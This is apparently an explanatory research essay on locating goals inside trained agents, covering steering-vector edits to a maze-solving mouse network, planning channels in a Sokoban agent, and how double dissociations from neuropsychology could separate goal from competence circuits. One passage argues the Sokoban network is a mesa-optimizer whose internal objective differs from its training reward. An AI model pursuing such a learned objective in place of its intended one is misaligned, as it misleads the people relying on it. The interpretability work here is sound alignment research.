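The root removes the effect of the path's length. For example, two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking circuits that the team did not find.

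These figures are not success rates. If each of ten moves had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would make all ten in a row only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. But it could still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn.

The edit worked less well the further the target was from the route between the mouse's start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner, but it still raised the mouse's chance of reaching distant squares. When the researchers instead copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right. This was its old destination, so its navigation still worked. The unedited mouse often goes there too when real cheese is far from the corner.

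### Adding and subtracting vectors

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, removed the cheese from the picture, recorded them again and took the difference. They subtracted this "cheese vector" from the layer's activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect.

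To make a "top-right vector", they altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a point higher up in the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised the team because the network had never been trained with such changes to its activations.

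Subtracting the cheese vector may simply stop the network from detecting the cheese. In several mazes, subtracting it made the mouse act exactly as if the maze contained no cheese, although the match failed in at least one maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This interpretation would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since a stronger signal that cheese is present would change little for a mouse that already detects it.

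### Did the edits change a goal or a percept?

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The single-activation edit is good evidence that something inside the network sets the mouse's destination and can change independently of its ability to get around walls. But the edited channels normally carry the cheese's location. They would also change if someone moved the cheese in the picture, and nobody would say that the mouse had acquired a new goal. The edit might likewise make the mouse perceive cheese where there is none, in which case its goals would stay the same and going to the empty square would be a mistake.

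One could reply that any goal in a network must consist of ordinary activations and connections, so a set of channels that draws the mouse to whatever location it encodes is a reasonable candidate for the mouse's target. If the network uses that location only to move the mouse there, detecting cheese at a square and heading for it may be the same thing.

However, the edit specifies a location, not a kind of object to pursue. To send the mouse to a red gem, a researcher would have to find the gem in each maze and edit the matching position. An edit that changed the goal itself from cheese to gems would work in every maze, and the network would find the gem without help. The cheese vector is not this kind of edit, because it works only for cheese in roughly one place. The top-right vector often transfers between mazes, but the corner is always in the same direction. Mini and colleagues suspect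 that this vector raises the priority of going to the corner, though it might instead signal an open path there.

*High-level interpretability*, a 2023 post on an alignment research forum, provides evidence that the mouse's network may have no general way to select an object. It describes probes for the locations of objects in networks from the same family. In the middle and later layers of a network trained to find cheese, the probes could locate the cheese and the mouse, but they located a red gem about as poorly as in an untrained network. A network trained to go to the corner retained less information about the cheese. The mouse's preference for cheese may therefore lie in the filters that determine which objects reach the later layers, in which case the network would have no variable to switch from "cheese" to "gem".

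The probes have serious limits. The gem was harder to locate even in the original picture, which may partly explain its low scores later on. According to the post, the method also can't distinguish a network that goes to cheese from one that avoids it, or an objective from other information the network uses to choose actions. It can't detect the goal of reaching the corner either, because every network the researchers tested kept track of the top right.

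A more decisive experiment would need an agent that uses the same percept for two purposes. Suppose that researchers trained a mouse to approach cheese when a light in the maze was green and to avoid it when the light was red. They could then edit the network and compare the mouse's behaviour under each light:

| What the edit changes | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| The percept of where the cheese is | Approaches the false location | Avoids the false location |
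| Whether to approach or avoid cheese | Avoids the real cheese | Approaches the real cheese |
| The destination itself | Goes to the chosen square | Goes to the chosen square |

If editing channel 55 produced the result in the first row, the channel would carry a percept. The result in the second row would be much stronger evidence of a separately stored goal, especially if a probe could still read the cheese's true location after the edit. The result in the third row would mean that the edit bypassed both the percept and the rule for using it.

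Sen Sharma and colleagues used a similar separation in their language model. An attention head compares a query, which determines what the head searches for, with keys that mark what is available, and then copies the corresponding values. In the heads that encode the next sub-task, they transferred either the queries or the keys and values. Editing the queries is closer to changing what the model searches for, while editing the keys and values is closer to changing what it finds.

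### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. An agent that plays well has to look many moves ahead.

Two teams studied the same type of network, called DRC. It has a memory and three layers, which it runs through three times before each move. Its designers did not build in a model of the game or a planning procedure. Training rewarded it only for success, giving 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and subtracting 0.1 for every step.

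In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the picture of the board. Together, their predictions for the whole board formed a map of connected routes from boxes to targets.

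These routes changed as the network ran. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grew at once. In some levels the network formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. In others it reassigned a box from one target to another. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the plans in its activations became more accurate.

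To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when they edited its own planned path, and in 56% to 81% when they edited the planned path of a box. Random patterns of similar size had this effect in at most 34% of cases on average.

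### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description of these plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly represent future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover about the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square at different times.

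The team also worked out much of how the connections build a plan:

1. Filters that respond to the colours of boxes, targets and the agent create short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They extend it straight ahead more strongly than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These stop the path and can spread back along it, which erases a dead end and lets another route develop.
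4. If a box could go in two directions from the same square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.
5. A separate group of channels picks out the next move at the agent's position, and the network's final layers turn it into an action.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also erased the stored values of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the success rate by 41.3%. They found the same kinds of channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

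Editing these channels also controlled the agent better than editing along a probe's direction. Edits to the box channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the channels that represent the agent's path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes partly relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not cause the agent's moves.

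In a more extreme case, Okcu and colleagues recently trained a probe on a language model's activations. The probe predicted fairly well how strongly the model favoured a single move in a maze, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But when they edited the same activations to make the model choose a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits. Arghal and colleagues had a similar problem when they patched one layer at a time in a model navigating a grid maze. In larger networks, a plan or goal may be much easier to read than to change.

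### What plays the part of the objective

The path channels represent a plan, so changing them is not the same as changing the agent's goal. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built, a box that took the long route still ended up on a target. The agent even chose each box's target by planning, and could change that choice along the way.

A better candidate is the group of eight channels that mostly represent where the targets are, but like the mouse's cheese channels, they contain locations on the current board. The agent pushes boxes to targets in every level because a set of filters starts backward paths from squares of the targets' colour. If "get boxes onto targets" is stored anywhere in the network, much of it is in these fixed connections, which also do the first step of the planning.

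Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels also act as an internal measure of value. Targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network takes the route with the strongest activation. They therefore argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a system with its own search and objective, as Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized in 2019.

The internal measure differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so the reward favors short routes, but path activations do not get weaker as a route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter route only because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first. To test this, the researchers started the network with two plans for a box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was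 three squares short and the shorter one was two short, it chose the shorter one.

The first choice would lose the agent at least 0.6 points for the six extra squares. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this choice as evidence that the network values finding a valid plan quickly. But it could equally be evidence that the network values short routes and searches for them badly. The same filters find the routes and produce the apparent preference for short ones, so there may be no separate preference to edit. The argument that the network is a mesa-optimizer is stronger for the search, which the team traced through the network's connections, than for the objective.

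Their account is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Value and knowledge can also be mixed in an agent's critic, which estimates future reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes experiments that changed small details of a scene and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. The agent lived in a world with food, water, tools and diamonds. The estimates reflected when the agent could collect a diamond and how food and water affected its health. The critic also used the agent's inventory as a sign of how far an episode had progressed. This mixture is expected, because predicting reward requires knowing both what brings reward and how the world works.

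The Sokoban network does offer a clear example of an edit to competence. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they connected a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that maintain and extend its plans 1.2 times as strong. The network still pushed boxes to the same targets, but it could now solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 by 15.

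A researcher might make a matching edit to the goal by changing the colour filters so that backward paths started from another kind of square. If the agent then planned equally well towards those squares in every level, it would be hard to argue that the edit had only made it misperceive one location. Together, the two edits would resemble a double dissociation, the pattern neuropsychologists look for to show that two abilities are separate.

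## Double dissociation and what it can prove

Neuropsychologists infer what parts a healthy mind has by comparing what brain-damaged patients can still do with what they have lost. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. This is weak evidence that the tasks depend on different parts, because the impaired task may simply be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run. Both tasks use the knee, but running puts more strain on it.

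A double dissociation adds a second patient, who can still do the task that the first patient cannot but has lost the ability to do the other one.

### Ruling out a difference in difficulty

Suppose that two tasks draw on one resource, such as the healthy tissue in a single brain region, and that having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. Here are the scores of four imaginary patients:

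| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 40% |
| Ben | 40% | 90% |
| Carla | 95% | 70% |
| Dev | 10% | 30% |

Anna's scores alone could mean that Task 2 is harder. But Anna beats Ben on Task 1, so she must have more of the resource than he does. She should then do at least as well as Ben on Task 2, yet she scores 50 points lower. No single resource of this kind can explain both patients' scores.

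Carla also does better on Task 1 than on Task 2, while Dev does the reverse. However, Carla beats Dev on both tasks, so she may just have less damage. Damage to a single resource could produce their scores if performance on Task 1 held up under mild damage and then collapsed, while performance on Task 2 declined steadily. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), credits this point to the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. The scores can rule out a single resource only if each patient beats the other on one of the tasks by more than chance would explain.

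### From brain regions to parts of the mind

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955 as a way to find out which brain regions serve which functions. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If patients could still tell things apart by touch, this might mean only that sight is more vulnerable to temporal damage. Teuber therefore wanted a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that made it hard to tell things apart by touch but not by sight.

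Karl Lashley's experiments on rats had already shown why a single dissociation could mislead. Rats that had learned a complex maze did much worse after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was. Rats in a simpler maze could lose up to 50% without doing worse. A rat with a 30% lesion would therefore do much worse only in the complex maze, which is a single dissociation, even though neither skill depended on a particular part of the cortex.

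Teuber said researchers needed double dissociation for "conclusive proof". By 1968, another neuropsychologist, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had objected that the conclusion doesn't follow logically.

Cognitive neuropsychologists, whose field emerged in the 1960s, are more interested in the parts of the mind than in the regions of the brain, and they usually don't require the two patients to have lesions in different places. Their early work on memory shows how they reason. In the leading model at the time, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but couldn't store new events in long-term memory.

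KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, did not fit the model in which information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. He could recall only the first of two digits he heard, but he learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to Shallice that KF had this pattern, Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible. The case shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

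According to Davies, this kind of reasoning relies on several assumptions:

1. The mind has somewhat independent components.
2. Damage can weaken or remove components, but it doesn't add new ones or make the rest reorganise on a large scale.
3. All healthy people have the same components.
4. There is a reasonable chance that damage will hit one component and spare another.

The first assumption comes close to the conclusion, so double dissociations are better suited to finding out which components the mind has than to showing that it has any. The second assumption is doubtful for patients tested long after an injury. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a neural network that modelled reading and then retrained it. Just after the damage, word frequency and spelling regularity had only a small combined effect on the network's reading. Retraining turned this into a strong dissociation. A patient's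 pattern of abilities may likewise depend as much on recovery as on the original injury.

### Two lesions in one reading network

Some brain-damaged patients read abstract words, such as "loss", better than concrete ones, such as "dog", and others show the opposite pattern. One patient, CAV, correctly read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, correctly read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The obvious explanation is that the mind has a separate component for each type of word.

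*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) produced both patterns in a network that had no such components. The network, taken from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), had learned to turn the spellings of 40 words into their meanings and then into their sounds. It represented each meaning as a pattern of 98 features, such as "soft" or "found in woods". Connections from the letters gave a rough version of the meaning, which a loop through a group of "clean-up" units then refined.

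Plaut damaged the network in two places:

| Lesion | Words that suffered more |
|---|---|
| 20% of the connections from the letters to the first hidden units | Abstract |
| 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units | Concrete |

Every connection helped with both types of word, but the two types relied on the connections to different degrees. Concrete words had more features, and their features tended to occur together, so the clean-up loop became good at restoring them from a poor first version. Abstract words had fewer features and depended more on an accurate first version.

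The connections to remove were chosen at random, and the choice affected the result. Malharin and colleagues report that damage in either place could produce either pattern, although each place mostly produced one of them. Two simulated patients with the same amount of damage in the same pathway could therefore form a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that researchers should be careful about what they infer from individual patients, since a striking case may not be typical of its kind of damage.

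Malharin and colleagues tried the same thing in a simpler network, which had less room to develop specialised parts. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, copied each version ten times, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of either the letter-to-meaning connections or the connections among meaning units.

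When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, almost all the copies did worse on concrete words.

Their test for a double dissociation was lenient, because it counted any difference between the two types of word. If a lesion affected both types about equally, random variation would still leave some copies worse at one type and some worse at the other. The consistent effect of the second lesion is harder to explain as chance. Malharin and colleagues interpret it as a division of labour, in which the connections among the meaning units specialise in keeping concrete words distinct. They call this "partial modularity", although nobody designed the network to have it.

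### Small networks and large ones

In small networks, even a single connection can matter a great deal. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to copy a string of eight binary digits. There was one exception. If the first four digits were all 0 or all 1, the network had to flip the last three, so that 11110101 became 11110010. The exception covered 32 of the 256 possible strings. In a network with 16 hidden units, damage had these effects:

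| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0% |
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| Scale every connection by the same factor | 0% | 96.9% |

The first two rows are a clear double dissociation. But the removed connections didn't perform either task by themselves, so we can't infer that the network had one part for the rule and another for the exception.

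The pattern disappeared when the two researchers moved to larger networks, and Bullinaria explains why in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). An output unit adds up contributions from many hidden units. Suppose the total is +3 and the unit outputs 1 whenever the total is above zero. In a small network, one hidden unit might contribute +5 and the others −2 between them, so losing that unit would leave −2 and change the output. In a large network, the biggest contribution might be +0.3, and losing it would still leave +2.7. Bullinaria found that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before no single unit has too much influence.

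In these larger networks, only single dissociations remained, and damage always impaired the irregular items first. Regular items withstand more damage because training on one also improves the others, so the network learns them more securely. When Bullinaria trained a reading network on "dint", it also got better at "tint", because the two words need similar changes to the connections, whereas training it on "pint" made it worse at "tint".

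Bullinaria thinks that the two findings are compatible, although Plaut's looks like a counterexample. The two sites in Plaut's network did different jobs, and the network relied on them to different extents for concrete and abstract words. In Bullinaria's view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the sites "modules". Some authors use the word only for innate, self-contained systems, while others require neither property. He suggests that the field would be less confused if everyone stopped using it.

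He also found an exception to his conclusion. Networks learn common items more securely than rare ones, and regular items more securely than irregular ones. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on irregular items that appeared far more often than the regular ones. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, light damage mostly destroyed the regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. He could find amounts of damage that gave a true double dissociation when he compared removing hidden units with removing connections.

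This required a careful balance between frequency and regularity. Real languages may come close to that balance, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. The result also depended on how he damaged the network. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, note that researchers have often assumed that different methods of damage have equivalent effects.

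Problems that arise before or during learning can produce an even stronger contrast. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tenses of English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. In another version, they kept all the connections but left the regular ending out of 60% of the examples, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it. This network learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. The undamaged network used a single system for both kinds of verb and got every verb right. McClelland and Lupyan don't claim that the simulation accurately models real children, who would probably mishear parts of the exceptions too.

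### Looking inside the damaged networks

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) investigated whether such results reflect specialised units. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task, again with 16 hidden units, and removed one unit at a time. In an average network, removing any one of about five units harmed performance on the exception more than on the rule, and removing any one of about four harmed performance on the rule more. Removing any other unit affected both about equally or had no effect.

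They then examined what each unit had responded to before the damage. In one network, ten units each tracked a single digit of the input, and removing any one of them mainly impaired the rule. Three units responded to the strings that required flipping, and removing any one of these mainly impaired the exception. The remaining three had no clear role, and removing them did little harm. Nobody had assigned these roles, so the specialisation came from training.

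On a second task, in which networks classified logical arguments, the effects of removing a unit matched its role less exactly. One unit responded to arguments of the form "if … then" and "not both … and", but removing it impaired only the classification of "if … then" arguments. Other units could evidently classify the "not both … and" arguments well enough without it, so the damage alone would suggest that the unit handled only "if … then" arguments.

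Medler and colleagues conclude that a network must have some specialised units or regions to show a double dissociation, but that the dissociation is a poor guide to what those units or regions do. The first claim may not hold generally, because their networks had at most 16 hidden units, and Bullinaria's work suggests that single units have unusually large effects in networks of that size.

### One process that can go wrong in two directions

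The argument about Anna and Ben assumes that damage always leaves a patient with less of something. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. For example, a short-sighted person can read a book but not a distant road sign, while a long-sighted person can read the sign but not the book. Each person uses the same lens for both tasks, but their focus is off in opposite directions.

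Networks can behave in the same way. Davies describes an experiment in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed a single number that multiplied the total input to each hidden unit. The network did better on new items than on exceptions when they lowered the number from its value in training, and the reverse when they raised it.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a "reversed association", in which scores on two tasks rise together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. A third person, with a cataract, would complete the pattern in the eyesight example:

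| Person | Reading a book | Reading a distant sign |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 90% | 40% |
| Long-sighted | 40% | 90% |
| With a cataract | 30% | 30% |

From the first person to the second, one score rises and the other falls. Both scores are lower for the person with the cataract than for either of the others. If each score either always rose or always fell as the focus moved in one direction, focus alone couldn't produce all three rows. Something else must also vary, in this case the cloudiness of the lens.

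A reversed association is therefore better evidence for more than one process. But it still doesn't show that each task has its own system, because focus and clarity both matter for both tasks.

### Is there a general rule?

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) argues that no general rule lets us infer the structure of the mind from a double dissociation. For example, some people are allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and others are allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods with almost all the same machinery, and only some small chemical details differ. But someone who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude from the allergies that people have two digestive systems.

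In another of Chater's examples, the two tasks may normally use the same body parts. People usually stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but can't write with it. Someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from how people can work around an injury.

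Defenders of the method could fairly reply that the prawn and peanut cases reveal a real difference, but the dissociation doesn't show how large it is. Two tasks might share everything except one tiny component each, and the patients' scores could still be as far apart as if the tasks relied on entirely separate systems.

Chater thinks that even a single dissociation in a patient can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. One patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria's networks, which read all words by a single route, never produced this pattern, however he damaged them. The case counts against models of that kind, whether or not anyone finds a patient with the opposite problem.

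### Weighing the evidence

Davies accepts that many systems can produce a double dissociation but argues that it can still be useful evidence. No scientific evidence logically guarantees the theory that best explains it. The strength of a double dissociation as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the tasks had separate systems than if they shared one.

An experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow shows how to estimate part of this. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each without a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of its original level, while performance on irregular verbs fell to 50% or less. Only one copy had the reverse pattern. The chance that two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore:

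2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

In an earlier paper, *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett had argued that such cases are just the two tails of a bell curve. The calculation supports their view that one network can produce both patterns, but it also shows that this happens rarely. If damage to a network with two separate routes produced both patterns more often, a double dissociation would be evidence for two routes.

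The 1.3 in a million chance applies only to pairs picked at random, but neuropsychologists publish unusual cases and look for patients who contrast with them. Someone who searched all 13,720 copies would find the one with the rare pattern, which forms a double dissociation with any of the 126 with the opposite pattern. The frequency of each pattern is therefore more informative. Plunkett and Bandelow expect two separate routes to give a more even balance than the 126 to 1 from their single network. In real patients, however, an uneven balance might only reflect where strokes and injuries usually occur.

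Davies also shows why Teuber's requirement of different lesion sites is useful. He imagines a brain with two locations and chooses illustrative probabilities. If one system performs both tasks, two patients have a 0.001 chance of forming a double dissociation. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to be spread throughout the brain or to sit in separate locations. If they are spread out, the chance is again 0.001. If they are separate, it is 0.1 when the patients' lesions are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place.

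If we don't know where the lesions are, we average 0.1 and 0 to get 0.05, then average 0.05 and 0.001 to get 0.0255. A double dissociation is then 25.5 times as likely with two systems as with one. If we know that the lesions are in different places, we average 0.1 and 0.001 to get 0.0505, and the ratio rises to 50.5.

This extra support depends on both patients having the same layout. If each system were independently equally likely to be in either location in each patient, knowing where the lesions were would add nothing. The conclusion also depends on other evidence. If that evidence made one system 100 times as likely as two, a ratio of 25.5 would still leave one system about four times as likely.

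### When no double dissociation appears

Separate systems don't always produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater imagine an arithmetic network of 400 units, with 100 used only for long multiplication, 100 only for long division and 200 for both. A lesion that destroyed 10 units at random would leave the multiplication units untouched about 5% of the time. For a lesion of 40 units, the chance would fall to about 1 in 200,000. Larger lesions would almost always damage both systems, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that there was only one.

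Selective damage is more likely in a brain that keeps related cells together, but the arrangement of cells can also hide a division. If two systems are next to each other, the same stroke may usually damage both. If they are spread through the same tissue, almost any injury will affect both, however independently they work. The earlier example of two units that stored the sum and the difference of two numbers is an extreme case, because removing units could not destroy one number and spare the other.

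Backup systems can also hide a loss. In one of the reading models Davies discusses, a word's spelling can lead to its sound either directly or through its meaning. Both routes can handle irregular words, so destroying the route through meaning may not affect how well the model reads them. Bullinaria and Chater found that relearning after damage could create, remove or reverse a dissociation in small networks, while in larger networks it made up for the damage completely.

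Sometimes researchers haven't yet found the right patient. They first described HM in 1957, but didn't describe KF, who had the opposite pattern, until 1969.

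## Testing for separate goal and competence circuits

Researchers who study artificial networks can cause the damage they want to study instead of waiting for a patient who has it. They can copy one network thousands of times, damage each copy differently and test every copy on the same problems. They can also damage targets that no stroke could isolate, such as a direction in the space of activations that involves hundreds of units.

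### Lesions that don't follow units

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations at three levels. The earlier example of two units that store the column of a target, *g*, and the distance to the next obstacle, *c*, can illustrate them:

- If one unit outputs *g* and the other *c*, silencing a unit removes one number and spares the other. This is separation by units.
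- If the units output *g* + *c* and *g* − *c*, as in the earlier example, the directions for *g* and *c* are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them.
- If the units output *g* and *g* + *c*, a change in *g* moves both units and a change in *c* moves only the second. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis. A general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, still separates them.

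To find such a split in a real network, Saha and colleagues trained a map that divides the activations into a subspace for each of two tasks and a remainder. Each subspace had to contain enough information for a simple linear readout to do its task. They then ran the network on new trials, zeroed one subspace at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index (DDI) is:

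DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger side effect)

An intended drop is the loss of accuracy on the task whose subspace they zeroed, and a side effect is the loss on the other task. In one experiment, ten networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, and a context signal told them which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies:

| Zeroed part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
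|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is a strong result, because guessing is right half the time, so a lesion that removes all the relevant information lowers accuracy by only about 0.37. Only general linear maps produced this result. Separating by units or by rotation gave an index near zero.

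The main experiment used networks that had each learned 11 tasks. In one of these tasks, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. The networks came in two versions, which differed in the function that each unit applies to its input:

| Type of network | Units | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
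| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Someone who lesioned only units in the tanh networks would have concluded that the two tasks shared all their machinery.

A flexible map might create a split that isn't there, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on the motion and colour networks. Maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions gave an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real maps. The search also failed, as it should, when one task in a pair included or shared the other's central computation. The best index in any setting was then about 0.05. For the 11-task networks, however, they saved whichever version of a map did best on a rough substitute for the index. This favours high scores, so those results call for some caution.

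These results don't transfer directly to goals. The two tasks in the high-scoring pair share no computation, and each subspace could do its task alone. Goal and competence are two factors in a single task, and the agent needs both a destination and route-finding to produce a move, so the training objective would have to change. The goal subspace might have to predict which target the agent will reach, and the competence subspace its next step towards a given target.

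The context signal in the motion and colour networks is a closer analogue of a goal, because it determines which question the network answers. One direction in the activations predicted the context almost perfectly, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The signal arrives again at every time step, so the network may have replaced what the researchers removed. Alternatively, it may have used other directions all along.

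### Lesions in language models

Results from language models are less clear-cut. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. They looked for a circuit for each of ten main tasks in five models. A circuit here is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the activations outside it are replaced with activations from a different input.

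Circuits for tasks about form shared few connections with circuits for the other kind of task. The median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit, was 0.11. But two circuits for form overlapped by only 0.15, so the low overlap between kinds is not evidence of one unified part for form. Hanna and colleagues did find a separation when they ran one task's circuit on another task. The circuit recovered a median of 11% of performance between tasks about form and 14% between tasks of the other kind, but only 1% to 5% between tasks of different kinds. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same networks depending on whether they measure how many connections circuits share or how well one task's circuit performs another task.

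Hanna and colleagues also warn against setting activations to zero, because activations are rarely zero in normal operation. Lesions can miss parts that contribute to a task but aren't essential to it, so the team checked that each circuit was enough to do the task.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) seems at first to provide the kind of double dissociation that neuropsychologists look for. It describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model produce text resembling the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Guided by a classifier trained on patients' transcripts, the search added heads to the set being removed, called a lesion, until the model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions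 for making a sandwich resembled the chosen type. The search found lesions of both types in many of the 11 models.

However, the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and prompt shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. On new prompts, the lesioned models' language was still worse than normal, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of deficit. Adding a direction to the activations instead produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, according to the classifier, compared with 1 of 139 after lesions in the same models.

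A network may also have specialised parts that all depend on a common core. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1% of a model's parameters, choosing those that mattered in every language. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Zeroing parameters that mattered mostly for one language did narrower damage and preserved the model's overall function. Their main measure was how well the models predicted brain activity in people listening to a story, not how well they handled language. Still, a similar pattern is a reasonable guess for an agent, whose goal and competence could each have their own parts and also rely on shared layers that process the image.

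### A double dissociation between goal and competence

The mouse in the maze is a convenient subject because it sometimes runs to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The test needs two lesions. Lesion A should change which target the mouse chooses without impairing its navigation, and lesion B should impair its navigation without changing its choice of target.

The experimenter runs the intact network and both lesioned copies in the same mazes. The share of runs that reach either target within a time limit measures competence, and the share of those successful runs that end at the cheese measures choice. Brown and Young collected the same kind of data from their maze agents, including how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

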